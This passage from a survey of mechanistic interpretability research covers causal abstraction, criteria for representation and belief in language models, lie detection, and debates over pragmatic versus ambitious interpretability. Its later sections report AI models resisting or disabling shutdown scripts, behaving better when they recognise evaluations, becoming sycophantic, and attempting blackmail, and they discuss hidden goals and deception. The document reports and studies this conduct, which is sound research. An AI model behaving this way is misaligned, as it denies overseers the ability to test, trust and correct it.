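Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, even a rock implements any program, because someone can always pair its states with the program's. Geiger, Harding and Icard grant that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since the map would in principle let a researcher control the output as the algorithm describes. But they deny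 that every implementation is a good explanation. They want explanations that also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training.

They illustrate this with two circuits for the pairs task, applied to a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. One circuit checks whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, then compares the answers. The other also checks the shapes, but calculates the final answer directly from all four items. It never records whether the faces match, but a researcher can infer this from the values it does record. For example, if the shapes match and the final answer is "no", the faces must differ. With a suitable translation, the second circuit therefore implements the first.

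The difference matters when the task changes. If the faces are replaced with arrows, Geiger, Harding and Icard would expect a child who uses the first method to succeed, because the child can substitute "the arrows match" for "the faces match". The second method has no separate step that can be replaced in this way.

By this standard, the map that failed on new names did not provide a good explanation. It also gives researchers a reason to prefer linear maps without assuming that networks must store everything linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as a change of currency when the task is to judge whether a price falls within a range. They know of no variable in a large pretrained language model that requires a non-linear map, though researchers have found non-linear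 representations in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear maps, but say they can't formally justify the preference.

### Constraints from linguistics

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, proposes using theories about the task to restrict alignment maps. It focuses on phonology (the study of sound systems) and morphology (the study of how words are built).

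English plurals show how such a restriction might work. The plural ending sounds like "s" in "cats" and like "z" in "dogs", depending on whether the sound before it is voiced, meaning that the vocal cords vibrate. If a speech model has a variable for voicing, a map fitted to words ending in t and d should also work on words ending in p and b. A map that needed a separate setting for each consonant would fail the test, however well it fitted the original words.

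The main attraction is that hypotheses become easier to refute. But a failed map would be hard to interpret, because the network might solve the task with categories that linguists do not use. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, and they would have excluded it if they had allowed only maps based on how people add.

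### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work in the same way, without first specifying how either one works. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since they can't examine every such network, they create variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour. They then measure how well a linear transformation converts one network's activations into another's.

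In each of n rounds, they check for both networks whether the network is more similar to its own variant than to the other network. If the two share an interpretation, this should happen about half the time. With s as the number of times it happens, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. The score is 1 if a network is closer to its own variant in 100 of them, 0.5 if in 150, and 0 if in all 200.

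Sun and Toneva tried the method on six algorithms they wrote by hand, which check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. Each algorithm had 100 networks. Networks with the same algorithm scored highly, the average within the sorting group was 0.43, and the average between sorting and counting networks was 0.01. On the Mary and John task, the average between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

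A pluralist would expect the sorting networks to agree only partially, because two networks can both sort first and still sort differently. Sun and Toneva also argue that equivalence makes sense only relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Once researchers choose a level, though, whether two networks are equivalent depends on the networks.

The method is circular on real models, because researchers must already know which components don't matter to create the variants. Each of Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits would imply a different set of components that don't matter. The comparison also uses linear transformations, so it might miss a shared algorithm that two networks encode in non-linearly related ways.

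### Does the evidence refute realism?

Realists can mean that there are facts about what a network computes and that an explanation can get them wrong. These experiments don't count against that claim. Sutter and colleagues' result is alarming because a flexible map can make a random Pythia model appear to do the Mary and John task when it does not.

A stronger form of realism holds that one set of parts is correct for every purpose. The evidence doesn't refute this view either, but it shows that a perfect score on the usual tests can't establish it. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If two decompositions of a network agreed about every possible intervention and every new input, no experiment could favour one over the other, and there would be little point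 in calling either the real one. The competing decompositions in these studies agreed only on the tests that researchers ran, so further experiments may still distinguish them.

Realists could start with networks whose algorithms are already known, such as Sun and Toneva's 600 networks, some of which sort while others count. Researchers could give these networks to colleagues without revealing the algorithms and ask them to find the parts using sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and alignment maps. If different teams repeatedly recovered the right algorithm and rejected the wrong ones, there would be better grounds for trusting the same methods on GPT-2.

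## When does a network represent something, and when does it believe it?

A team that identified a network's parts would still have to work out what each part represents. A successful probe is not enough to show this, since Méloux and colleagues could predict the sentiment of film reviews even from a BERT model with random weights.

Part of the trouble is that "representation" has several meanings. Machine learning researchers use it for almost any activation. Philosophers of cognitive science usually reserve it for an internal state that stands for something and helps explain what the system does. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort the meanings into three levels:

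- **Information:** The state depends statistically on something in the world. At this level, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.
- **Usable information:** The information is relevant to the system's goals, or a later stage could easily read it. Signals leaving the eye contain the identity of an object, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder can extract it.
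- **Used information:** The state affects what the system does. Some neurons in a monkey's brain respond to the direction in which dots are moving, and interfering with them changes the monkey's judgement of that direction.

Baker and colleagues do not rank these levels, because each suits different research. An engineer who wants to adapt a trained network to a new task needs it only to contain usable information, whereas someone explaining the network's present behaviour needs to know which information it uses. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers placed their publications at a less demanding level than their own thinking about representation, and none placed them at a more demanding one.

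The word "feature" causes a separate confusion because it can mean either a vehicle or its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a 2024 post for interpretability researchers, gives the example of a classifier that uses fur to tell animals from objects. "We found a fur feature" could mean that the classifier relies on fur (the content) or that researchers have located the neuron or direction that represents fur (the vehicle). Williams and colleagues point out that the first claim is about what a model has learned to represent, and the second is about how the model encodes it. The difference also matters for experiments, because one vehicle can carry several contents, so changing it may change all of them.

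### Three criteria and their experiments

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** The activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

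Information is the easiest to test. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information they share is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half of a set of reviews are positive, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about sentiment.

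To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher changes the activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give the same predictions. The model's output should then get worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the researcher has removed the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the intervention has changed the verb's tense, but the model still uses the information that the subject is singular.

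Because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, Harding requires the change to affect every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. No experiment can check every such probe, so she suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

The misrepresentation test applies to the model's errors. If BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, it may have represented "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can test this by changing the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again without changing other properties. If the misrepresentation caused the error, BERT should become more confident that the sentence is grammatical. Ordinary patching is less suitable here, because the model may also have misrepresented the sentence that supplies the new activations.

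It is hard to say what a state represents unless it can be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds the same way to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. If we consider only the information it carries, the area represents "face or face-like socket" and is never wrong. It misrepresents the socket only if its function is to recognise faces.

### Sentiment or topic?

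If a collection has equal numbers of restaurant and film reviews, with 90% of the restaurant reviews positive and 90% of the film reviews negative, a probe that detects only the topic would get 90% of the sentiment labels right. A researcher can discover this by testing the probe on positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, where it would always be wrong.

If the probe passes, the activations contain information about sentiment, but the network might still base its recommendations on topic. Researchers can test this by erasing the sentiment information and checking whether the recommendations get worse. A common method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe, removes the direction that the probe uses, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer detect sentiment.

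Harding argues that this method can't separate sentiment from topic if the network stores them in overlapping directions. Suppose that an activation has two numbers. The sentiment probe reads the first number, while the topic probe adds 0.6 times the first to 0.8 times the second. The researcher starts with (1, 1) and can change it in two ways:

| Activation | Sentiment reading | Topic reading |
|---|---|---|
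| Original, (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| After erasing the sentiment direction, (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| After a change that preserves topic, (0, 1.75) | 0 | 1.4 |

Erasing the sentiment direction also weakens the topic reading, so either loss could explain worse recommendations. The other change removes sentiment and leaves topic unchanged. Harding suggests finding such changes in a real network by adjusting the activations step by step, with a penalty for altering the other probes' predictions. Some overlap is unavoidable when a network represents more properties than its activations have dimensions. Erasure can also miss information that only a non-linear probe can read, although she thinks it still gives rough evidence about what information the network uses.

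Her alternative works only if the researcher thinks of topic as a possible confounder. The new activation might also be one the network never produces by itself, the problem Grant and colleagues found with other interventions. If no change can separate the two properties, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

### What determines the content?

These tests check a proposed content but don't explain what would make it correct. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two main principles in philosophers' theories of content. Under the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or was trained. Under the use principle, a state's content depends on what the state leads the system to do. The information principle works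 well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. The use principle handles abstract ideas better, but a state's use often fits several possible contents, so many theories combine the two principles.

Even together, they may not settle the matter. Researchers have known for decades that certain cells in a frog's brain respond to small, dark, moving spots and help the frog catch prey, but Baker and colleagues report that experts still disagree about whether the cells represent "frog food" or "small moving objects".

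Other theories rely on structural correspondence. A map represents a city because the relations between points on the map match the relations between places. Artiga (2024) explains that this kind of representation is meant to pick out processes that are hard to explain without representations. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory accepts both correlation and correspondence as bases for representation, provided that the system's internal processes exploit them to perform a task.

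*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives an example of what such a structure could explain. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed a GPT model 60 pairs of colour codes and names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the colour space, so that every name had a new code but the relations between colours stayed the same, it scored 36%. When they shuffled the pairs at random, it scored 13%. The model may have represented how the colours relate to one another, since memorised pairs can't easily explain these results.

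However, rotation preserves those relations, so structure alone can't determine which point stands for red. The theory needs a link to actual colours or to how the model uses the word "red". It also needs limits on what counts as a match, because Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible enough map could match even a random network to an algorithm.

Yetman also criticises Harding for defining representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city. Similarly, attributing a representation to a model should help explain its behaviour across many tasks. This is a good objection for anyone who wants to monitor a model in new situations, although an experiment has to start with some task.

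Yetman's objection to the misrepresentation criterion, that a representation can be mostly wrong without causing failure, is weaker. For example, a map that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on them. But Harding requires only that error be possible, and accepts that errors usually, but not always, make performance worse.

### When is a representation a belief?

A model could represent that a sentence is about Paris without representing whether it is true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore look for an internal mark of truth or falsity that the model uses to decide what to write. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this is hard to do with a language model, which can't collect winnings and may not want them. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that language models offered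 too little behaviour to infer beliefs from, partly because they did not plan over long periods. That reason for looking inside the model is weaker now that models work as agents on long tasks, but researchers still have far better access to a model's internal states than to a person's.

They propose four criteria:

| Criterion | A possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Compare them with settled facts, including negated sentences | "True" and "easy to verify online" give the same answers on most usable test questions |
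| **Coherence:** the readings fit together logically | Compare a sentence with its negation, its paraphrases, and longer sentences that contain it | "Believed by most Westerners" can also be coherent |
| **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works across subjects | Fit a probe to sentences about cities and test it on plants or numbers | The model may track truth differently in different subjects |
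| **Use:** the model relies on the reading to decide what to write | Push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, then ask what to take out in the rain | Nobody knows enough about the model's overall algorithm to predict every effect |

Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the right answer. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd. If a probe assigns a probability of 0.7 to "even" and 0.6 to "odd", the total is 1.3 instead of 1, so these can't be coherent degrees of belief.

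Herrmann and Levinstein think that belief comes in degrees, because a representation can meet each of their criteria to a greater or lesser extent. The more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like. This seems sensible, since people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. But Herrmann and Levinstein don't explain how to weigh the criteria against each other. One probe might be 95% accurate about cities and fail on everything else, while another is 80% accurate on every subject. The second would probably be more useful for monitoring a model, but their framework gives no way to decide which probe has found the better candidate for belief.

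Uniformity, the requirement that a model represent truth the same way across subjects, is an odd criterion for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because a representation that changed from subject to subject would be hard to use, and they expect better tools to reveal uniformity that simple probes miss. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found different directions for affirmative and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against a single direction for truth. Even so, a model could track truth reliably in a hundred separate ways, and its beliefs would be no less real because researchers had trouble finding them. It would be clearer to treat uniformity as a standard for methods of detecting belief.

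Use is the hardest criterion to test. Changing a noun from singular to plural has an obvious effect on the next verb, but the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but write different things. Friedman and Duede's objection also applies here, since a state that guides answers might be an acceptance rather than a belief.

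### Lies and honest mistakes

Lie detectors depend on these criteria because a false statement is not always a lie. On the standard definition that Williams and colleagues give, a liar makes a false statement to someone without believing it. Stricter definitions require the speaker to believe it is false. A model that invents a reference and has no view about whether the reference exists meets the belief condition of the standard definition but not of the stricter ones.

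Suppose a model tells a patient that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe. If its internal state marks the claim as true, the model has made a mistake, and its developers should correct its medical knowledge. If the state marks the claim as false, the model may be lying, and the developers should respond differently.

The accuracy criterion makes it hard to tell these cases apart. Researchers test accuracy on facts the model should have learned, where truth and belief coincide, so a probe can succeed by tracking either one. A better test would use misconceptions that the model repeats consistently and acts on. A probe for belief should classify those sentences as true, while a probe for truth should classify them as false. Herrmann and Levinstein hope to extend their approach to systematically false beliefs, but only after establishing a method for true ones.

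Deception is a broader category than lying. Williams and colleagues define it as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, which is possible without saying anything false. A footballer can do it with a feint, and a model could do it by not mentioning a side effect. To identify deception in this sense, researchers have to detect a model's intentions as well as its beliefs.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by weakening the definition of deception. They might say a model deceives if it keeps giving answers that predictably mislead users, whatever happens inside it. Williams and colleagues object that this removes the reason to look for deception in a model's activations. They are right that this definition makes internal evidence unnecessary for deciding whether a model deceives, but researchers could still use such evidence to find out why it misleads people.

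### Logging what a system thinks

Chalmers proposes that interpretability researchers try to identify propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "there is a war", and an attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it or wanting it. A list of active concepts doesn't identify the proposition, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the attitude, because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

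The long-term aim is a "thought logger", a system that records another system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or most important.

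Existing methods fall well short of this. In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, researchers corrupt a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" and then look for the layers that bring back the answer "Paris". They can then edit one of those layers so that the model places the tower in Rome. The edited model may advise tourists to fly to Rome, but when given "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method probably hasn't found a robust representation of the fact. The method also handles only one fact at a time and has so far been used to find knowledge, not goals.

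Probes have made more progress on propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and used a third to match them, as in "Greg lives in Italy". They can read combinations without training a new probe for each sentence, but only for types of fact that they chose in advance. The probes also do not show whether the model believes that Greg lives in Italy, is supposing it for the sake of argument, or wants it to be true.

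### Objections to the word "belief"

Critics such as Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan doubt that language models have beliefs, partly because the models are trained only to predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about many things because it helped them reproduce. Tracking truth might also help a model predict text. This reply defeats the argument from training, but it shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that current models may have none.

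Some critics also describe language models as giant look-up tables that return memorised patterns. Yetman answers with an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on moves from the board game Othello. When they withheld a quarter of the possible games from training and tested the network on the full range, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time. The researchers could also read the state of the board from the network's activations, and when they edited those activations to change a black piece to a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represents the board. Yetman leaves open whether such representations amount to beliefs, and Baker and colleagues think a system could have representations at all three of their levels without having a mind or understanding anything.

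Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute by using the term "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat can have them, because it can represent the current temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. Chalmers also accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be crude terms that researchers will have to refine for AI systems. The broader term lets researchers study models' goals before settling whether models have minds, but it supports weaker conclusions, because a system with these attitudes can display false information without lying, as a faulty thermostat does.

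Safety researchers can often report their findings without using the word "belief". For example, they might have evidence that a model marked a statement as false, relied on that mark in other tasks, and told the user that the statement was true. Developers would have good reason to investigate this behavior, whether or not philosophers called it a lie.

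## Why do some practitioners judge interpretability by its usefulness?

Some interpretability researchers want to judge a method by what people can do with it, and they doubt that anyone will fully explain a large network soon. Similarly, developers can investigate a suspicious answer without settling whether the model that gave it has beliefs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Neel Nanda and his colleagues now choose problems they think will help artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work) turn out well, and they measure progress on concrete tasks.

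Google DeepMind's team was writing for other interpretability researchers, not replying to philosophers, and it uses "pragmatic" in the everyday sense. But it offers a rival to Lin and Liu's standard, which is whether the evidence for a mechanism excludes other mechanisms. The team wants to judge interpretability work, including ambitious reverse-engineering, by whether it made progress on a problem that matters.

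### Why the DeepMind team changed course

Google DeepMind's team opens with an example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical option when it detected one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method, and the researchers understood very little of what else was happening in the model. Google DeepMind's team considers this an unusually clear example of useful work without deep understanding, though it says its views come from many projects. A day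 later, Nanda opened a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the same case.

The team had also grown disappointed with ambitious work, including its own. Many features can share the same neurons or spread over several layers. Current models write long chains of reasoning, call tools and react to the results, so a single pass through the network is a small part of what needs explaining. Sparse autoencoders leave a persistent error, and self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret.

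Google DeepMind's team suspects that networks combine some understandable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Past successes came from studying that structure, and the team is willing to leave much of the rest unexplained. This is reasonable for diagnosing common behaviour but riskier for rare behaviour, since a model's worst actions might depend on those messy rules.

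The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is a better argument for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and improved the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and using few dictionary elements. But nobody expected the error to reach zero or could say what a smaller error implied about what the tool could do. The team learned more from testing whether a classifier built from a few dictionary elements would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, as it should if the elements represent meaningful properties. For the most part, it did not. The team then cut back its work on autoencoders, although it still recommends them for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as elements that show whether a model can recall facts about a person or place.

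### Proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's team calls the larger goal of a project its North Star and the measurable stand-in its proxy task. A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers more confident that they had moved towards the North Star. For example, the North Star might be to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to find it. The DeepMind team praises this experiment but points out that the researchers had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so a good text search could partly solve the task.

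Proxy tasks can also test understanding. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length, with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over an earlier step. The base model could continue fairly well once "Wait" was in the text. They therefore guessed that the base model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. To test this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

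For open-ended projects, the team suggests about two weeks of free exploration, followed by a search for a task that confirms the result. Researchers may choose this task after seeing the result, which weakens the confirmation because someone who considers enough tasks will eventually find one that fits. Repeating the chosen task on fresh data would help.

The team wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, whatever the task. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team didn't need to examine the model's activations. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, Gemini always complied. Palisade, an AI safety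 research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after this kind of change. The DeepMind team speculates that models specialised for coding treat the script as a puzzle, but it can't investigate because the models are closed.

### From insight to action

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a similar standard for the whole field. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. They grade work on concreteness (how precisely it specifies an action) and validation (how well it shows that the action helps). A paper scores low on concreteness if its only recommendation is that its findings could inform safety research. Work by Lisa Schut and colleagues does well on both criteria, because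 they extracted new chess concepts from a network and human players could learn them.

The Mary and John circuit falls into the lowest category because the researchers who found it recommended no action. Orgad and colleagues say the field needs such exploratory work but gives researchers too little reason to go further. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who thought they were not actionable enough. Researchers also often fail to compare their methods with simpler ones. On the AxBench benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

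The definition of an action is hard to apply because it depends on whether developers would have made the same decision without the interpretability findings, and nobody can rerun a development team as they can rerun a network. A fair test would be to give two groups of engineers the same faulty model and show the findings to only one group. Orgad and colleagues provide a checklist that is easier to use, which covers whether a method beats standard baselines, works across settings and random seeds, leaves the model's other abilities intact, and gives its audience useful explanations.

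They also argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour rather than an artefact of the analysis. Success is some evidence of this, but an application can succeed for other reasons. They cite model editing as an example of well-validated work, yet the edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome changed only some of the model's answers about the tower.

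In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts is more positive about the field's record. Google DeepMind's team credits him with making some of its points earlier. He answers the claim that nobody can understand neural networks by arguing that these networks are closed, deterministic systems that humans built, so they should be easier to study than living things. This argument is only half right, because humans built the training process but not the computation it produced.

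Potts has better answers to the claim that interpretability has not improved any models. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way of tracing what drives an image classifier's decisions and used it to find a better classifier. Potts also responds to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's claim that simple systems with more computing power always overtake systems built around human knowledge. Early transformers gave each token a label for its absolute position in the text, and extra computing power would not have overcome the limits of this scheme. Researchers studied the networks, identified those limits and designed the alternatives that helped today's models handle very long texts.

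But Potts counts even informal, ad hoc analysis of a network as interpretability, which makes it hard for the field to fail. He uses a narrower standard when discussing safety. In 2025, GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. OpenAI detected the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through what Potts calls free-form analysis, and changed the training and the system prompt. Potts does not count this as a success for interpretability because, as far as the public knows, OpenAI did not analyse circuits or activations, but it would be a success under his earlier definition. The narrower standard seems better, since otherwise any developer who investigates a fault is doing interpretability.

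Potts concluded in August 2025 that he could not point to a safety success story. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came soon afterwards, is a good candidate for one.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, defended the ambitious goal within days of the DeepMind announcement. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which takes many experiments and can leave a misleading picture. A proper debugger quickly reveals wrong assumptions the programmer did not know about. Gao also expects AGI to be very different from current models, and he argues that people who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

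Gao thinks ambitious researchers can measure their progress too. They can replace a feature's activations with those predicted from its written description and check whether the model still performs well. They can also use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. All current methods score zero on the strictest tests, so Gao wants researchers to start with easier tests and progress to harder ones.

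Gao's main evidence is his team's work on sparse circuits. The team trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. In these models, it explained behaviours roughly as complex as the Mary and John task with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Wang and colleagues' circuit for that task has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all, and leaves out the MLPs. Gao's team also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole range of training text, whereas Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences similar to those in the task.

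The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because Gao's team built its networks to be easy to understand, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing model, GPT-2 Small. Gao acknowledges this difference but expects that his team can extend the approach to existing models. He also says randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. He hopes the work will lead to an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

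A commenter objected that full understanding is unattainable because a large model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. A researcher who wanted to answer even one question with certainty would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model undermines the answer. The commenter saw little reason to call Gao's goal ambitious if Gao only wants answers that are more reliable than the pragmatists'. The commenter still liked most of the projects Gao recommends, and suspected that the two sides might not disagree much about what to do.

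In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a more surprising argument for the ambitious side. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons have one main job, so researchers can study them directly instead of training autoencoders. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, found early circuits in InceptionV1 with Chris Olah. They had found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer. In a model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he now finds 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

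In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he also estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

If Cammarata is right, one of the DeepMind team's reasons for giving up on full understanding is much weaker. But he calls his view a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what he counts as one job and which weak activations he ignores. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Labelling neurons is also only part of an explanation, as the dispute over the algebra network showed.

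A commenter on the DeepMind post raised a broader objection, arguing that curiosity drives the most important discoveries and that nobody can predict their uses. Newton, for example, could not have chosen to work on mechanics by asking what it would achieve within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It also admits that it struggles to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering, so its advice is partly based on a guess about what other researchers are doing.

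### When success on a proxy task misleads

Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the real goal. Google DeepMind's team itself gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. If every lie in the benchmark comes with an admission, the score can't show whether the detector recognises lies or only admissions. To find out, researchers would need to add lies without admissions and admissions without lies, such as a character in a play saying "I should lie now".

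The Sonnet 4.5 result also has more than one possible explanation. Steering may have stopped the model from recognising the test and so revealed how it would normally behave, or the vector may have contained something related to misalignment and caused the bad behaviour directly. Google DeepMind's team raises the second possibility but doubts it. The team also reports that many steering vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail. A researcher who measured only whether the model mentioned tests could not have distinguished these vectors from the one that changed its behaviour.

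Pragmatists can reply that the real goal concerns models that don't exist yet, so nobody can test it yet. Even a perfect account of Sonnet 4.5 would not show that its successors work the same way. The DeepMind team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how success on a proxy task could fail to reflect what they care about, to test on different data, and to replace the task when it stops tracking the goal. Joshi and colleagues want nearly the same, but they would also have researchers write down which explanations they have not ruled out.

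Commenters disagreed about which proxies are most informative. Researchers can force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret is" and let it finish the sentence. The DeepMind team found this trick surprisingly good at extracting secrets, but one commenter expected smarter models to resist it, and suggested making a current model aware of the trick to see whether it still works. One of the post's authors agreed that such artificial models can test a narrow prediction, but preferred to study real behaviour in real models where possible. The author also doubted that freely exploring an artificial model would reveal much about other models.

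Méloux and colleagues say that a usefulness score can also mislead without a null model. To interpret the 8% in the Sonnet 4.5 case, a researcher would want to know how often the model misbehaves when steered equally strongly along unrelated directions. If the rate were about the same, the increase could be a side effect of steering itself.

The best pragmatist response is that simple baselines already provide some protection, because a sparse autoencoder earns no credit if prompting works as well. But a baseline shows whether a method is worth using, while a null model shows whether its success depends on what it has supposedly found. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders edited facts about as well as fully trained ones. An engineer who only wants to edit facts can ignore this result, but it matters to one who reads an autoencoder's dictionary to learn what a model is planning.

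A newer method shows how researchers can combine the two standards. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. So in principle, the two copies could develop a code in which odd phrases carry information a human reader would miss.

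The method still did well by the pragmatists' standard. On a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents given these descriptions outperformed the baselines. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic also used the descriptions to find cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked the audit findings with independent methods, which was sensible because a good benchmark score does not show that any particular description is true.

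### Anthropic's interpretability team changes its priorities

A year after the DeepMind announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more attention to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic science on how models reason and generalise.

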